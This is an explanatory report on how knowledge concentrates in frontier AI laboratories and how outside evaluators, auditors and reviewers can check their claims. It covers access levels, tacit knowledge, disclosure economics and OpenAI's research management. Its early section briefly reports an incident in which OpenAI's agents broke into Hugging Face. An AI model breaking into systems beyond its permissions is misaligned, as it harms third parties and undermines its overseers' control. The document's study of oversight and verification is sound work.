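# Knowledge concentration and external verification in frontier AI laboratories

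## What frontier laboratories know and who can check it

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The term usually refers to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are a partly separate case because they publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models, so outsiders can run those models without asking permission.

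Some staff at frontier laboratories hold much of what is known about the most capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the laboratories. Similarly, when a company says that its model cannot do some dangerous thing, or that its safeguards work, most of the people who have to rely on that claim have no way to check it.

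### Kinds of knowledge

Training methods and data are the most familiar kind of laboratory knowledge. A full account of the data would include the share of each source and language, the amount of text generated by other models, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the role of human contractors. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed the public record of what outside evaluators had received. No frontier company appeared to have told evaluators much about its training data beyond which topics it had excluded, which hazardous topics it had kept, and which fields the later stages of training covered.

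Laboratories also have less visible knowledge from failed experiments. For example, a laboratory may learn that a data mixture makes a model worse, or that a method that works on a small model fails on a large one. A competitor who knew this could avoid repeating the experiment. Outside checkers also need to know about failures, because a success from a single attempt is stronger evidence than one picked from twenty attempts.

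Companies also know how they divide their compute, the processing power they buy, among large training runs, small experiments and serving customers. Outsiders can estimate some of the total, but companies record the division in their internal accounts.

A laboratory also has results for unreleased models that its staff use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three at Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anyone who judged the company by its products in those months was judging older work.

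Incident records show what models did when something went wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside investigators reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts on OpenAI's premises, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Companies disclose other incidents to outsiders only in private. They had reported some of these only to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of frontier models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes these incidents.

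Only part of this knowledge is written down. Suppose a model is three weeks into training and its loss, the running measure of how badly it predicts the next word, suddenly jumps. The team's written guide tells staff to stop, go back to the last saved copy and train more cautiously from there. An engineer who has watched many such runs lets it continue because she thinks the jump will settle by itself. She is usually right but cannot fully explain how she knows. Her judgement is an example of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. An outsider can request the guide, but can learn her judgement only by interviewing her or working beside her, and then only in part. People also carry tacit knowledge with them, which is one reason companies are wary of visitors. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several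 companies could unintentionally pass it from one to another.

### Who might check a claim

The team that makes a claim sees the most evidence, including the code, logs and failed runs, but also has the most at stake. Other staff can usually try internal models and read shared documents, except where compartmentalisation restricts information to staff judged to need it. On some questions, very few people have all the relevant information. In a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's evaluators believed that the two Anthropic employees they worked with most closely were the two who knew most about measuring how much AI speeds up research at the company.

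A company's risk team sees test results before outsiders do and usually contributes to the risk report, the developer's written argument that the risks from its models are at a stated level. Staff who did not write the report can also review it. Anthropic published an internal review and an independent one by METR alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered its models as of summer 2025. The board has less direct access to the evidence and depends largely on what managers present to it. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors give boards and executives their full report, and everyone else a summary or a redacted version.

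Contracted evaluators are outsiders who work under an agreement with the company. They are not always paid. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though it discloses in *Featured Research* that companies supply model access and usage credits. Evaluators' access varies widely. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had unusually generous access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In 2025 Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

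Brundage and colleagues point out that the terms of these agreements are rarely public and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic each had the right to redact passages from the report on METR's 2026 investigations. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's, are a newer idea.

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown them several versions of their safety filters, with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. With this access, the institutes are well placed to test a safeguard by attacking it, but they learn much less about how a company spends its compute or how quickly its researchers work.

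Academics mostly test the commercial product. Its filters can hide what the underlying model can do, query limits can leave samples too small, and the company may withdraw the version under study. Academics can study a model in much more depth when its weights are published, but that model is different from the one in the product.

The public learns about frontier laboratories from their products, the press and what the companies choose to publish, mainly risk reports and system cards, in which developers report tests of a model at release. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages, and Zvi welcomed the detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But his approval depended on presuming that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", and readers of public documents can do little more than presume this. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on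 such public material, which rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

### Three levels of access

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define that term concretely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which combine how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they receive about it, and how much time they have.

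Black-box access means querying the model and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives a full view of them, including the activations (the values the network computes as it runs) and the gradients (which measure how changing the weights would change the result). Fine-tuning, which appears at the second level, is further training on chosen examples.

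| | AL1: black-box, minimal information | AL2 adds: grey-box, substantial information | AL3 adds: white-box, comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; copies saved during training; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; chains of thought; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; probabilities of output words; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the filters |
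| Training data | Topics left out and hazardous topics kept in; fields covered in fine-tuning | Nothing further | Detailed contents; how the company selected and cleaned the data |
| Deployment | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data access and the running of the model | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
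| Safeguards | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

If a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in a thousand tries on average, an evaluator with AL1 access, who sees only outputs, has about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing that answer in a thousand tries (0.999 to the power of 1,000). An evaluator with AL2 access can read the model's word probabilities and calculate the chance of the answer directly. Fine-tuning also helps by drawing out abilities that the model has but does not show under ordinary questioning.

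Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's standard of "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they relied on public information, so companies may be giving evaluators more access than they knew of. They think AL2 is already achievable. AL3 is further off, as they report that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. Practice could fall short even of AL1, since a week with a model is much less than 20 business days.

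### Verification, replication, review and audit

People use these words for any outside scrutiny of a laboratory, but the words refer to different activities, and a company can pass one and fail another.

Verification means having someone who did not make a claim check it against evidence that could show it to be false. The claim has to be specific. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a figure for training compute, which an outsider could check against usage logs. A signed assurance from the company would not count as evidence, because the company would sign it even if it were mistaken about the figure.

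Replication means repeating a study independently to see whether the result recurs. Replicating a test score requires the same model and the same harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and affects its score. Charnock and colleagues stress stable access because nobody outside a company can rerun a test once the company has replaced the version tested. Even a replicated score can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing.

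A critical review examines whether the evidence supports the developer's own argument. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. The first version of the review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses each major claim on dimensions that include adequacy of information. The reviewers had seen some nonpublic evidence, meaning internal data, documents or interviews that a laboratory shows a reviewer but does not publish.

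An audit against a standard checks whether a company follows rules set in advance by law, an industry standard or the company's own safety policy. Its value depends on the quality of the standard, since a company could pass by fully complying with a weak policy. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to include the verification of claims, and grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

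### Testing one claim

Take the claim "AI has doubled the pace of our research". METR spent from August to October 2026 on a question of this kind at Anthropic. The quantity at issue is AI research acceleration, the factor by which the use of AI speeds up the development of further AI:

acceleration = progress per month with AI ÷ progress per month that the same staff and compute would have made without AI

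Nobody can observe the denominator of that fraction, but a company can use its progress in an earlier period instead. If its models gained 10 points on some index in one year and 20 in the next, the pace has doubled, but if it also hired many more researchers and bought more compute, these account for part of the gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further cautions from METR that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, that an index may favour tasks that are easy to check, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that a laboratory needs more automation just to maintain its present pace.

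Even AL3 would not be enough to test this claim. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for testing a model's dangerous capabilities, and the levels don't include accounts of compute use, staff numbers or scores for successive unreleased models. Each group of checkers would need different information.

- The team making the claim has most of the data already. It needs a definition of progress and a baseline period fixed before anyone looks at the results, and preferably a trial in which chance decides which projects may use AI.
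- Other staff know how much faster their own work feels. They would need to see projects outside their group, with dates, outcomes and the ones that people abandoned.
- For the risk team and the board, the essential thing is the full series of model scores, unreleased models included, next to the growth of compute and headcount over the same months. Someone other than the claim's authors should do the analysis.
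- Contracted evaluators need those records and the means to question them. METR's list at Anthropic, which Zvi reproduces, included data on the efficiency of training methods, the attribution of progress to particular staff, internal surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews.
- A government institute would want comparable records from several laboratories, to tell whether one company had sped up or the whole industry had.
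- Academics would need dated scores with the harness and settings for each, continued access to the older models so that they could rerun the tests, and at least yearly figures for compute and staff. Without these they can measure only the pace of released models.
- Members of the public cannot analyse commit logs (the dated record of changes to a company's code) and should not have to. They would need a plain definition of "doubled", and a report from a reviewer who discloses who paid for the work, what the company withheld, and whether the conclusion depends on passages that the company removed.

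## Theory of why knowledge concentrates and private claims are hard to check

Some knowledge at a frontier AI laboratory stays with a few people because they cannot fully explain it. An engineer who lets a troubled training run continue, for example, could not write down everything she knows even if her employer asked her to. Other knowledge stays with a few people because the company withholds it. The difference matters to anyone checking a claim, because an order to publish cannot reveal know-how that nobody can put into words. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have studied both problems, mostly outside AI, and their theories fit the laboratories to different degrees.

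### Know-how that does not travel on paper

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowing, which rests on a distinction between focal and subsidiary awareness. Someone reading a sentence has focal awareness of its meaning and subsidiary awareness of the letters, relying on them without attending to them. People can describe what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of what they merely rely on. Focusing on one of those things does not help much, because it loses its meaning when separated from the whole. On this account, the engineer cannot fully explain her judgement because she relies on cues without attending to them.

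In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) traced how the know-how for building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after a period of military classification. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain.

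Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve transfers he traced, four involved a person moving for a long period. Nobody learned the skill from a go-between who had all the details but had never built a laser.

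One reason was that the people with working lasers did not know which features mattered. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

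Rivalry was the other reason. Most of the laboratories said they were open to visitors, but some answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The most helpful British laboratory was a government one, so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them.

Frontier laboratories have both the know-how and the rivalry, but the comparison with laser laboratories is inexact. Collins concedes that a new, experimental field probably illustrated his point unusually well. Engineers can also copy a training script exactly, which nobody could do with an electrode. Finally, it is clear whether a laser works, but no comparable test exists for a claim that a model is safe.

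*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement that took other laboratories much longer to reproduce. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, and the team's values went up to 400 million. Groups at several Western universities tried and failed to repeat the result. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. The Glasgow team measured a Q above 100 million in June 1999, after he had worked there for another week.

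Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that can pass between scientists in person. The table's last column adds invented examples set in a frontier laboratory. Collins places several of the sapphire examples under more than one kind.

| Kind | Why it does not travel in writing | In the sapphire experiment | At a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Doing trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time | The proportions of a data mixture |
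| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different variables, so nobody asks or tells | Hanging the crystal on a very short thread | A harness setting that staff never think to mention |
| Ostensive | Someone has to show it or point to it | How much grease on the thread is enough | What the chart of a healthy training run looks like |
| Unrecognised | The holder does it without knowing that it matters | Some of the handling of the thread and grease | The order in which an engineer tries repairs |
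| Uncognised, perhaps uncognisable | People can do it without knowing how | None, because both teams already shared the same scientific language | A sense of which experiment is worth running |

A cooperative company can reveal concealed knowledge by handing over documents. Outsiders can learn most of its other private knowledge only by watching the work, which is an argument for embedding evaluators in the company.

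The sapphire case also shows a risk of working so closely. The Glasgow team came to trust the Moscow results within days of arriving in Russia, before it had seen any high measurements. It kept that trust through months of failure, including three weeks on a crystal the Russian physicist had left behind. When the team wrote to him about the crystal, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that it was not as good as he had said. The team's trust turned out to be justified, but Collins remarks that the same sequence of events would almost count as disproof of a paranormal effect. An embedded evaluator might also come to believe careful and capable colleagues for reasons that no reader of the final report can inspect.

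Collins's remedy is for scientists to report how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and each new sample after that took around seven runs. An AI company could report the same for its test results with little effort.

### Relying on people who have seen the evidence

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having any of the evidence. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that such beliefs can be rational. An expert's assertion gives a layperson a reason to think that the expert has evidence for it, even if the layperson could not follow that evidence. Almassi (2007) recounts in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that Hardwig made the point repeatedly over the following decade. The world is too large, and time and individual intellect too limited, for anyone to gather the evidence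 for everything they believe.

The argument is weaker for a claim about an unreleased model. The belief about smoking rests on the work of thousands of researchers who could examine one another's data and gain a reputation by finding a mistake. An academic who hears that an unreleased model is safe has the training to judge the evidence but cannot see it, so she is in much the same position as a layperson. She has to rely on the word of the company that made the model, and perhaps on that of a reviewer to whom the company gave access.

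People inside a company also depend on one another. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, gives the example of a developer who knows that part of a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer sees this as an engineering trade-off, but it also affects users' privacy. If the developer raises the privacy problem, colleagues may discount the warning because ethics is outside a developer's role. Gogoll argues that the usual economic theory of hidden information, in which an agent knows something that the employer does not, fits such cases poorly because nobody is hiding anything, and instead different people know different parts of the problem and no one puts them together.

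An honest manager can therefore sign a false statement about a model, and reviewers have reason to interview people who had no part in writing the statement. Gogoll's argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often knowledge gets lost this way.

The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942 how science is supposed to deal with dependence on other people's word. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, lists his four norms:

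- communalism, the open sharing of findings
- universalism, which puts method above authority
- disinterestedness
- organised scepticism

Frontier laboratories depart from communalism whenever they withhold a method or a result. Disinterestedness is difficult for staff who own shares in the company whose model they are testing. Scepticism can survive inside a company if colleagues are free to challenge each other's results. Universalism is harder to maintain outside the company, because readers who cannot examine the method have to judge a claim by who made it.

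Merton's norms are ideals, and the laser builders, many of them in university departments, did not live up to them either. Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a claim. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten published papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' aims compatible with human values. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack test of its central claim. The sample is tiny, only one person coded it, and the confidence interval for the share with independent verification runs from zero to about 28 per cent. A paper also cannot cite a replication that comes after it. Even so, the result suggests that openness makes checking possible but doesn't supply people who have the time and incentive to do it.

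### Codified know-how and central control

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge, often cannot put it into words, and cannot get all of it to the planner in time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a US National Bureau of Economic Research volume, ask whether this argument still holds if AI can collect such knowledge and act on it.

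The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort. Ownership encourages it instead, because a manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if she and headquarters disagree about how to divide the proceeds.

Two numbers decide who should own the cafés. The first, λ, is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the return on effort. The second, α, is the share of the return that a manager could get without headquarters, between 0 and 1. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. With this rule, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés and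 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get a fifth of the return alone, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 per cent to justify central ownership by itself. Central ownership can also be better below this threshold, because it gives headquarters a stronger incentive to invest.

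The model represents Hayek's objection as knowledge that only the café's manager can own. Headquarters can own the café, but the café is worthless to it without her knowledge, so joint direction gains nothing and local ownership is better. AI weakens this objection in two ways. The first is codification. If an AI system can learn the manager's know-how from records, headquarters can own that know-how too, and the condition above applies again.

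The other channel is processing capacity. If headquarters can handle only K of its N cafés at a time, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, coordination has to multiply the return by about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés, but by only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence in retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to direct when shops mixed dough and handed out free samples. The combined share of the four largest US retailers has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. But these changes came with ordinary information technology, and other things may have caused much of them. The chapter leaves to future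 research whether AI adoption centralises decisions within firms. Hitzig also has a connection to the AI industry, since the slides that the two presented in September 2025 list Hitzig at OpenAI.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the know-how is often at headquarters. A restaurant chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI codifies the head office's skills and anyone can buy that AI, the local owner may no longer need the chain. This depends on AI spreading widely, which Goldfarb thinks is likely because earlier computing technologies did. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work* contains a more basic objection, quoting Hayek's remark that the knowledge he meant "cannot enter into statistics". If he was right, codification will always leave out some knowledge.

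At a frontier laboratory, the researchers are the people on the spot. Their code, messages and experiment logs are already on company servers, as are the transcripts of any AI agents that do research there. If a model learned from these records to judge training runs as well as an engineer does, the company would own a copy of her judgement that she could not take to a rival. Control over that knowledge would pass from her to whoever controls the model. Selling access to the model would spread the skill, as Goldfarb expects, but keeping the model for internal use would concentrate the skill further.

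Codification would also change the task of outside checkers, because know-how that the engineer could not explain would now be in a file that the company could refuse to share. An auditor allowed to query the model could learn more than any interview would have revealed, but other auditors would be no better off. Even permission has limits, because a model's weights are easy to copy but do not explain how it reaches its judgements.

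### Costly disclosure

A company that can show its evidence may choose not to. Outsiders might then assume the worst, and in a simple case this would force nearly every company to disclose. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect quality to be. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so every firm above 50 would do better by disclosing. The remaining silent firms would average 25, so those above 25 would disclose, and so on down to the bottom.

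The economists Boyan Jovanovic, in 1982, and Robert Verrecchia, in 1983, showed that this process stops early if disclosure is costly. The cost may include help to competitors as well as money. Call it c, and let t be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Firms below t are silent, so buyers expect t/2 from a silent firm. The firm at t gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, so

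t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If c is 20, every firm with a quality below 40 stays silent, and buyers assume a silent firm has a quality of 20. That estimate is right on average but wrong for almost every silent firm, because buyers can't tell a firm with a quality of 2 from one with a quality of 38. If c is 50 or more, no firm discloses and buyers learn nothing.

Firms also differ in how much they have to protect. In an invented extension of the example, disclosure costs half of the firms 20 and the other half 40, perhaps because their evidence would reveal a valuable training method, and buyers cannot tell which firms are which. If buyers value a silent firm at s, low-cost firms stay silent when their quality is below s + 20, and high-cost firms when theirs is below s + 40. Since s must equal the average quality of all silent firms, it is about 32. A high-cost firm with a quality of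 70 now stays silent, although it is better than most low-cost firms. A firm with a quality of 5 benefits from being grouped with such firms, because buyers now value it at 32 instead of 20. Trade secrecy therefore leads both weak firms and good firms with methods to protect to stay silent, and a reader cannot infer from silence alone which kind a laboratory is.

The model assumes that each firm knows its own quality, that disclosures are truthful, and that buyers can verify them. Gogoll's argument about scattered knowledge gives reason to doubt the first assumption. A laboratory can also issue a reassuring statement that nobody can check, and a bad laboratory can do so as easily as a good one. Laboratories can also disclose only part of their evidence.

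In this model, a trusted confidential auditor could still help by reporting only a conclusion, which would let a company prove its quality without showing its methods to rivals. Because t = 2c, lowering the cost c from 20 to 5 would lower the threshold t, below which companies stay silent, from 40 to 10. For hazardous technology, it matters which laboratories stay silent, because one very unsafe laboratory can do harm that several unexpectedly safe ones do not offset.

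### The weight of an endorsement

How much an auditor's approval is worth depends on how often the auditor would approve a false claim. All the figures in the following example are invented. Before any review, a reader thinks a laboratory's claim has a 0.70 chance of being true. The reviewer endorses true claims 95 per cent of the time and false ones 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the laboratory chose much of the evidence. After an endorsement, the chance that the claim is true is

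(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.665 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 0.85.

Now suppose that the laboratory can turn half of the negative reviews into endorsements, by removing the damaging passages or by pressing the reviewer. True claims then receive an endorsement 97.5 per cent of the time and false ones 70 per cent of the time, so the chance becomes

(0.70 × 0.975) ÷ (0.70 × 0.975 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.6825 ÷ 0.8925 ≈ 0.76.

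The endorsement used to add 15 percentage points to the reader's confidence and now adds about 6. If the laboratory could turn every negative review into an endorsement, an endorsement would add nothing. A reader who does not know the laboratory has this power will still be 85% confident, so readers need to know the terms of a review to judge how much it should count as evidence. The power weakens the endorsement as evidence even if the laboratory never uses it, as long as readers cannot tell whether it did.

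Unlike a right to change the text, a publication veto only lets the laboratory block negative reviews, so every endorsement that appears is genuine and still raises belief in the claim to 0.85. Readers who know that a review took place can treat its absence as a bad sign, since in this example a claim with a negative review has only about a 0.16 chance of being true. They can't do this if nobody announced the review, so announcing each review when it starts would remove much of the veto's power to mislead.

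A second reviewer helps only by adding new information. If two reviewers with these error rates erred independently, two endorsements would raise belief to about 0.93. If the second reviewer reads the same selected documents and makes the same mistakes, belief stays at 0.85, and adding more reviewers like this would not raise it.

### Secrecy against error correction

Laboratories have good reasons to keep some things secret. Details of a safety filter, for example, help people get around it. Goldfarb is optimistic about AI spreading power but accepts that it would also spread dangerous tools, including those for cyberattacks and advanced weapons. Navaie wants far more openness in safety research but still proposes four levels of disclosure to allow for hazardous information and commercial confidentiality. The need for tacit knowledge gives some protection, since a dangerous recipe may be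 as hard to follow as the early papers on the laser. Model weights lack this protection because a stolen copy works for anyone with suitable hardware. The risk of misuse therefore justifies secrecy most strongly for weights and working tools, and much less for a test score or a total of compute.

Openness can also help rivals and take up researchers' time. A scientist at a small laboratory told Collins that larger ones might pick up its ideas and develop them faster. One of the laser's inventors reported that requests for talks and conference appearances had stopped his development work for a full year. An AI company may also argue that its lead gives it time for safety work, but that is a reason for secrecy only if the company would use the time that way.

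Secrecy can also give companies a reason to invest in research. In an invented example, a company would have to spend 100 on experiments to find a better training method, which would be worth 150 to it if nobody else had it. If rivals could copy the method at once and competition cut its value to 60, the company would not run the experiments and nobody would get the method. Full secrecy isn't always necessary to prevent this. Two North American laboratories sold patent rights to their lasers while still publishing papers and receiving visitors. But a patent on a training method is harder to enforce, because rivals would use the method where the patent's owner cannot see it.

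The main harm of secrecy is that mistakes last longer. The laboratory that thought its electrodes needed precise machining could have learned otherwise from the group with the banister rail. The Russian physicist found his mistake about the crystal because people elsewhere told him they had tried to use it and failed. A closed laboratory gets fewer such corrections and has more trouble finding out which precautions it takes only out of habit. Secrecy also makes true claims harder to believe, as when Western physicists doubted a correct Russian measurement for years.

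The balance depends partly on whether outsiders can check a claim without learning how to reproduce the technology. A dated series of model scores could support a claim about the pace of progress without revealing a training method, but a full test of a safeguard may require details that an attacker could use. The balance also depends on how soon rivals would make the same discovery. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced type of TEA laser. If rivals are that close, secrecy protects the leader for at most about six months, while an error hidden from outsiders may last much longer.

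Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a false claim could do. In the Bayesian example, 30 per cent of claims are false and the reviewer rejects 60 per cent of those, so a review catches a false claim 18 per cent of the time. If acting on a false claim would cause harm L, and people act on the review, the review prevents 0.18L of harm on average. This benefit has to be weighed against the harm from showing the evidence and the harm from wrongly rejecting a true claim, which happens 3.5 per cent of the time. If L is the harm from a faulty chatbot feature, the harm from disclosure could easily be larger. If L is the harm from releasing a model that can help someone build a weapon, a review is worth a good deal of commercial harm, although publishing the evidence might itself help the weapon builder. If the laboratory can get half of the negative reviews changed to positive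 ones, the expected benefit falls to 0.09L.

A confidential review can keep most of that saving while reducing the harm, because only a few outsiders see the evidence. Everyone else then depends on those outsiders in the way Hardwig describes, and needs to know the terms on which they worked.

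## Accounts from inside on hierarchy and the passing on of know-how

Collins could visit the laser laboratories and question the people who had built the lasers. Few independent observers have studied frontier AI laboratories this way. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community, which overlaps with the laboratories but is a different group. Public knowledge of how the laboratories run research comes mainly from managers who give interviews, former staff, and unnamed sources quoted by journalists. These people chose to speak and have their own interests. A research chief on a podcast is also recruiting, and someone who resigned over a decision probably remembers it as a bad one. Confidentiality agreements limit what either can say. The most detailed accounts concern OpenAI.

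### From an idea to a large training run

At OpenAI, both managers and the researchers under them propose ideas, and they compete for computing power. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, described how projects are ranked in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. OpenAI had about 500 research staff at the time. The ranking guides how compute is allocated, and the allocation shows staff what the priorities are. Chen said that people get creative in trying to make "backroom deals" for GPUs, the processors used to train models.

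Spending 15 minutes on each of 300 projects would take 75 hours. Even Chen and Pachocki, the two people with the widest view of OpenAI's research, must therefore rely heavily on what team leaders tell them.

By June 2026 OpenAI was giving more direction from the top. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen described three research organisations. One works on pretraining, the first and largest stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Another works on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The third works on alignment and the remaining later stages, known as post-training. Each has three to five big bets in the company's plan, and these receive large blocks of compute. Managers also get a flexible pool to use on whatever they believe in.

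A researcher whose idea is not among the big bets therefore needs a manager willing to give it computing power from the pool. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times story based on accounts from ten current and former employees, describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said those who worked on anything other than language models often got nothing, or too little to test their idea properly. When executives refuse credits for an idea, the company never finds out whether it was bad.

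The best public figures on the next stage, small experiments, come from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its models and methods. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Tülu 3 project, wrote about it in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. The project post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models, ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and had more than 20 authors. At least 80 per cent of the experiments used the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and usually finished in under a day on 8 or 32 GPUs. About 19 per cent used a model with 70 billion parameters and took two or three days. Only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion parameters, and each used 256 GPUs for several days. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved models, many of them trained in the project's last few weeks.

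Lambert advises companies to keep their core training teams small, preferably in one room. Everyone on a team of that size can see the small-scale results. He advises separating only groups whose work does not interact. For example, a group that defines the model's character can work at some distance from one that develops training algorithms. He also thinks a training team needs to be isolated from the company's other goals, because the hardest part is keeping everybody on a single task for months.

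The decision to scale up belongs to fewer people. A laboratory does only a few large pretraining runs a year, so improvements compete for a place in them. In Lambert's view, a company can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but it cannot enlarge the group that makes the final choices about data and architecture. This can't be confirmed from Tülu 3, because it was a post-training project and used about ten target tests, while a frontier laboratory uses hundreds. Lambert's account of the companies relies on off-the-record conversations with their leaders.

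Failures are a large part of what a laboratory learns. Chen said that OpenAI spends more compute on exploration than on training the models it releases. According to the summary published with his June interview, failed bets still produce valuable write-ups, which would save other teams from repeating the experiments if those teams are allowed to read them. Outsiders learn much less about failed experiments. Navaie lists weak incentives for publishing negative results among the habits of mainstream AI research, and only one of the ten alignment papers in the pilot sample passed the pilot's test for complete reporting.

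### Research taste

Research taste is judgement about which experiments are worth running. It matters because compute is scarce. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five gets four times as many successes from the same compute as one whose ideas work one time in twenty.

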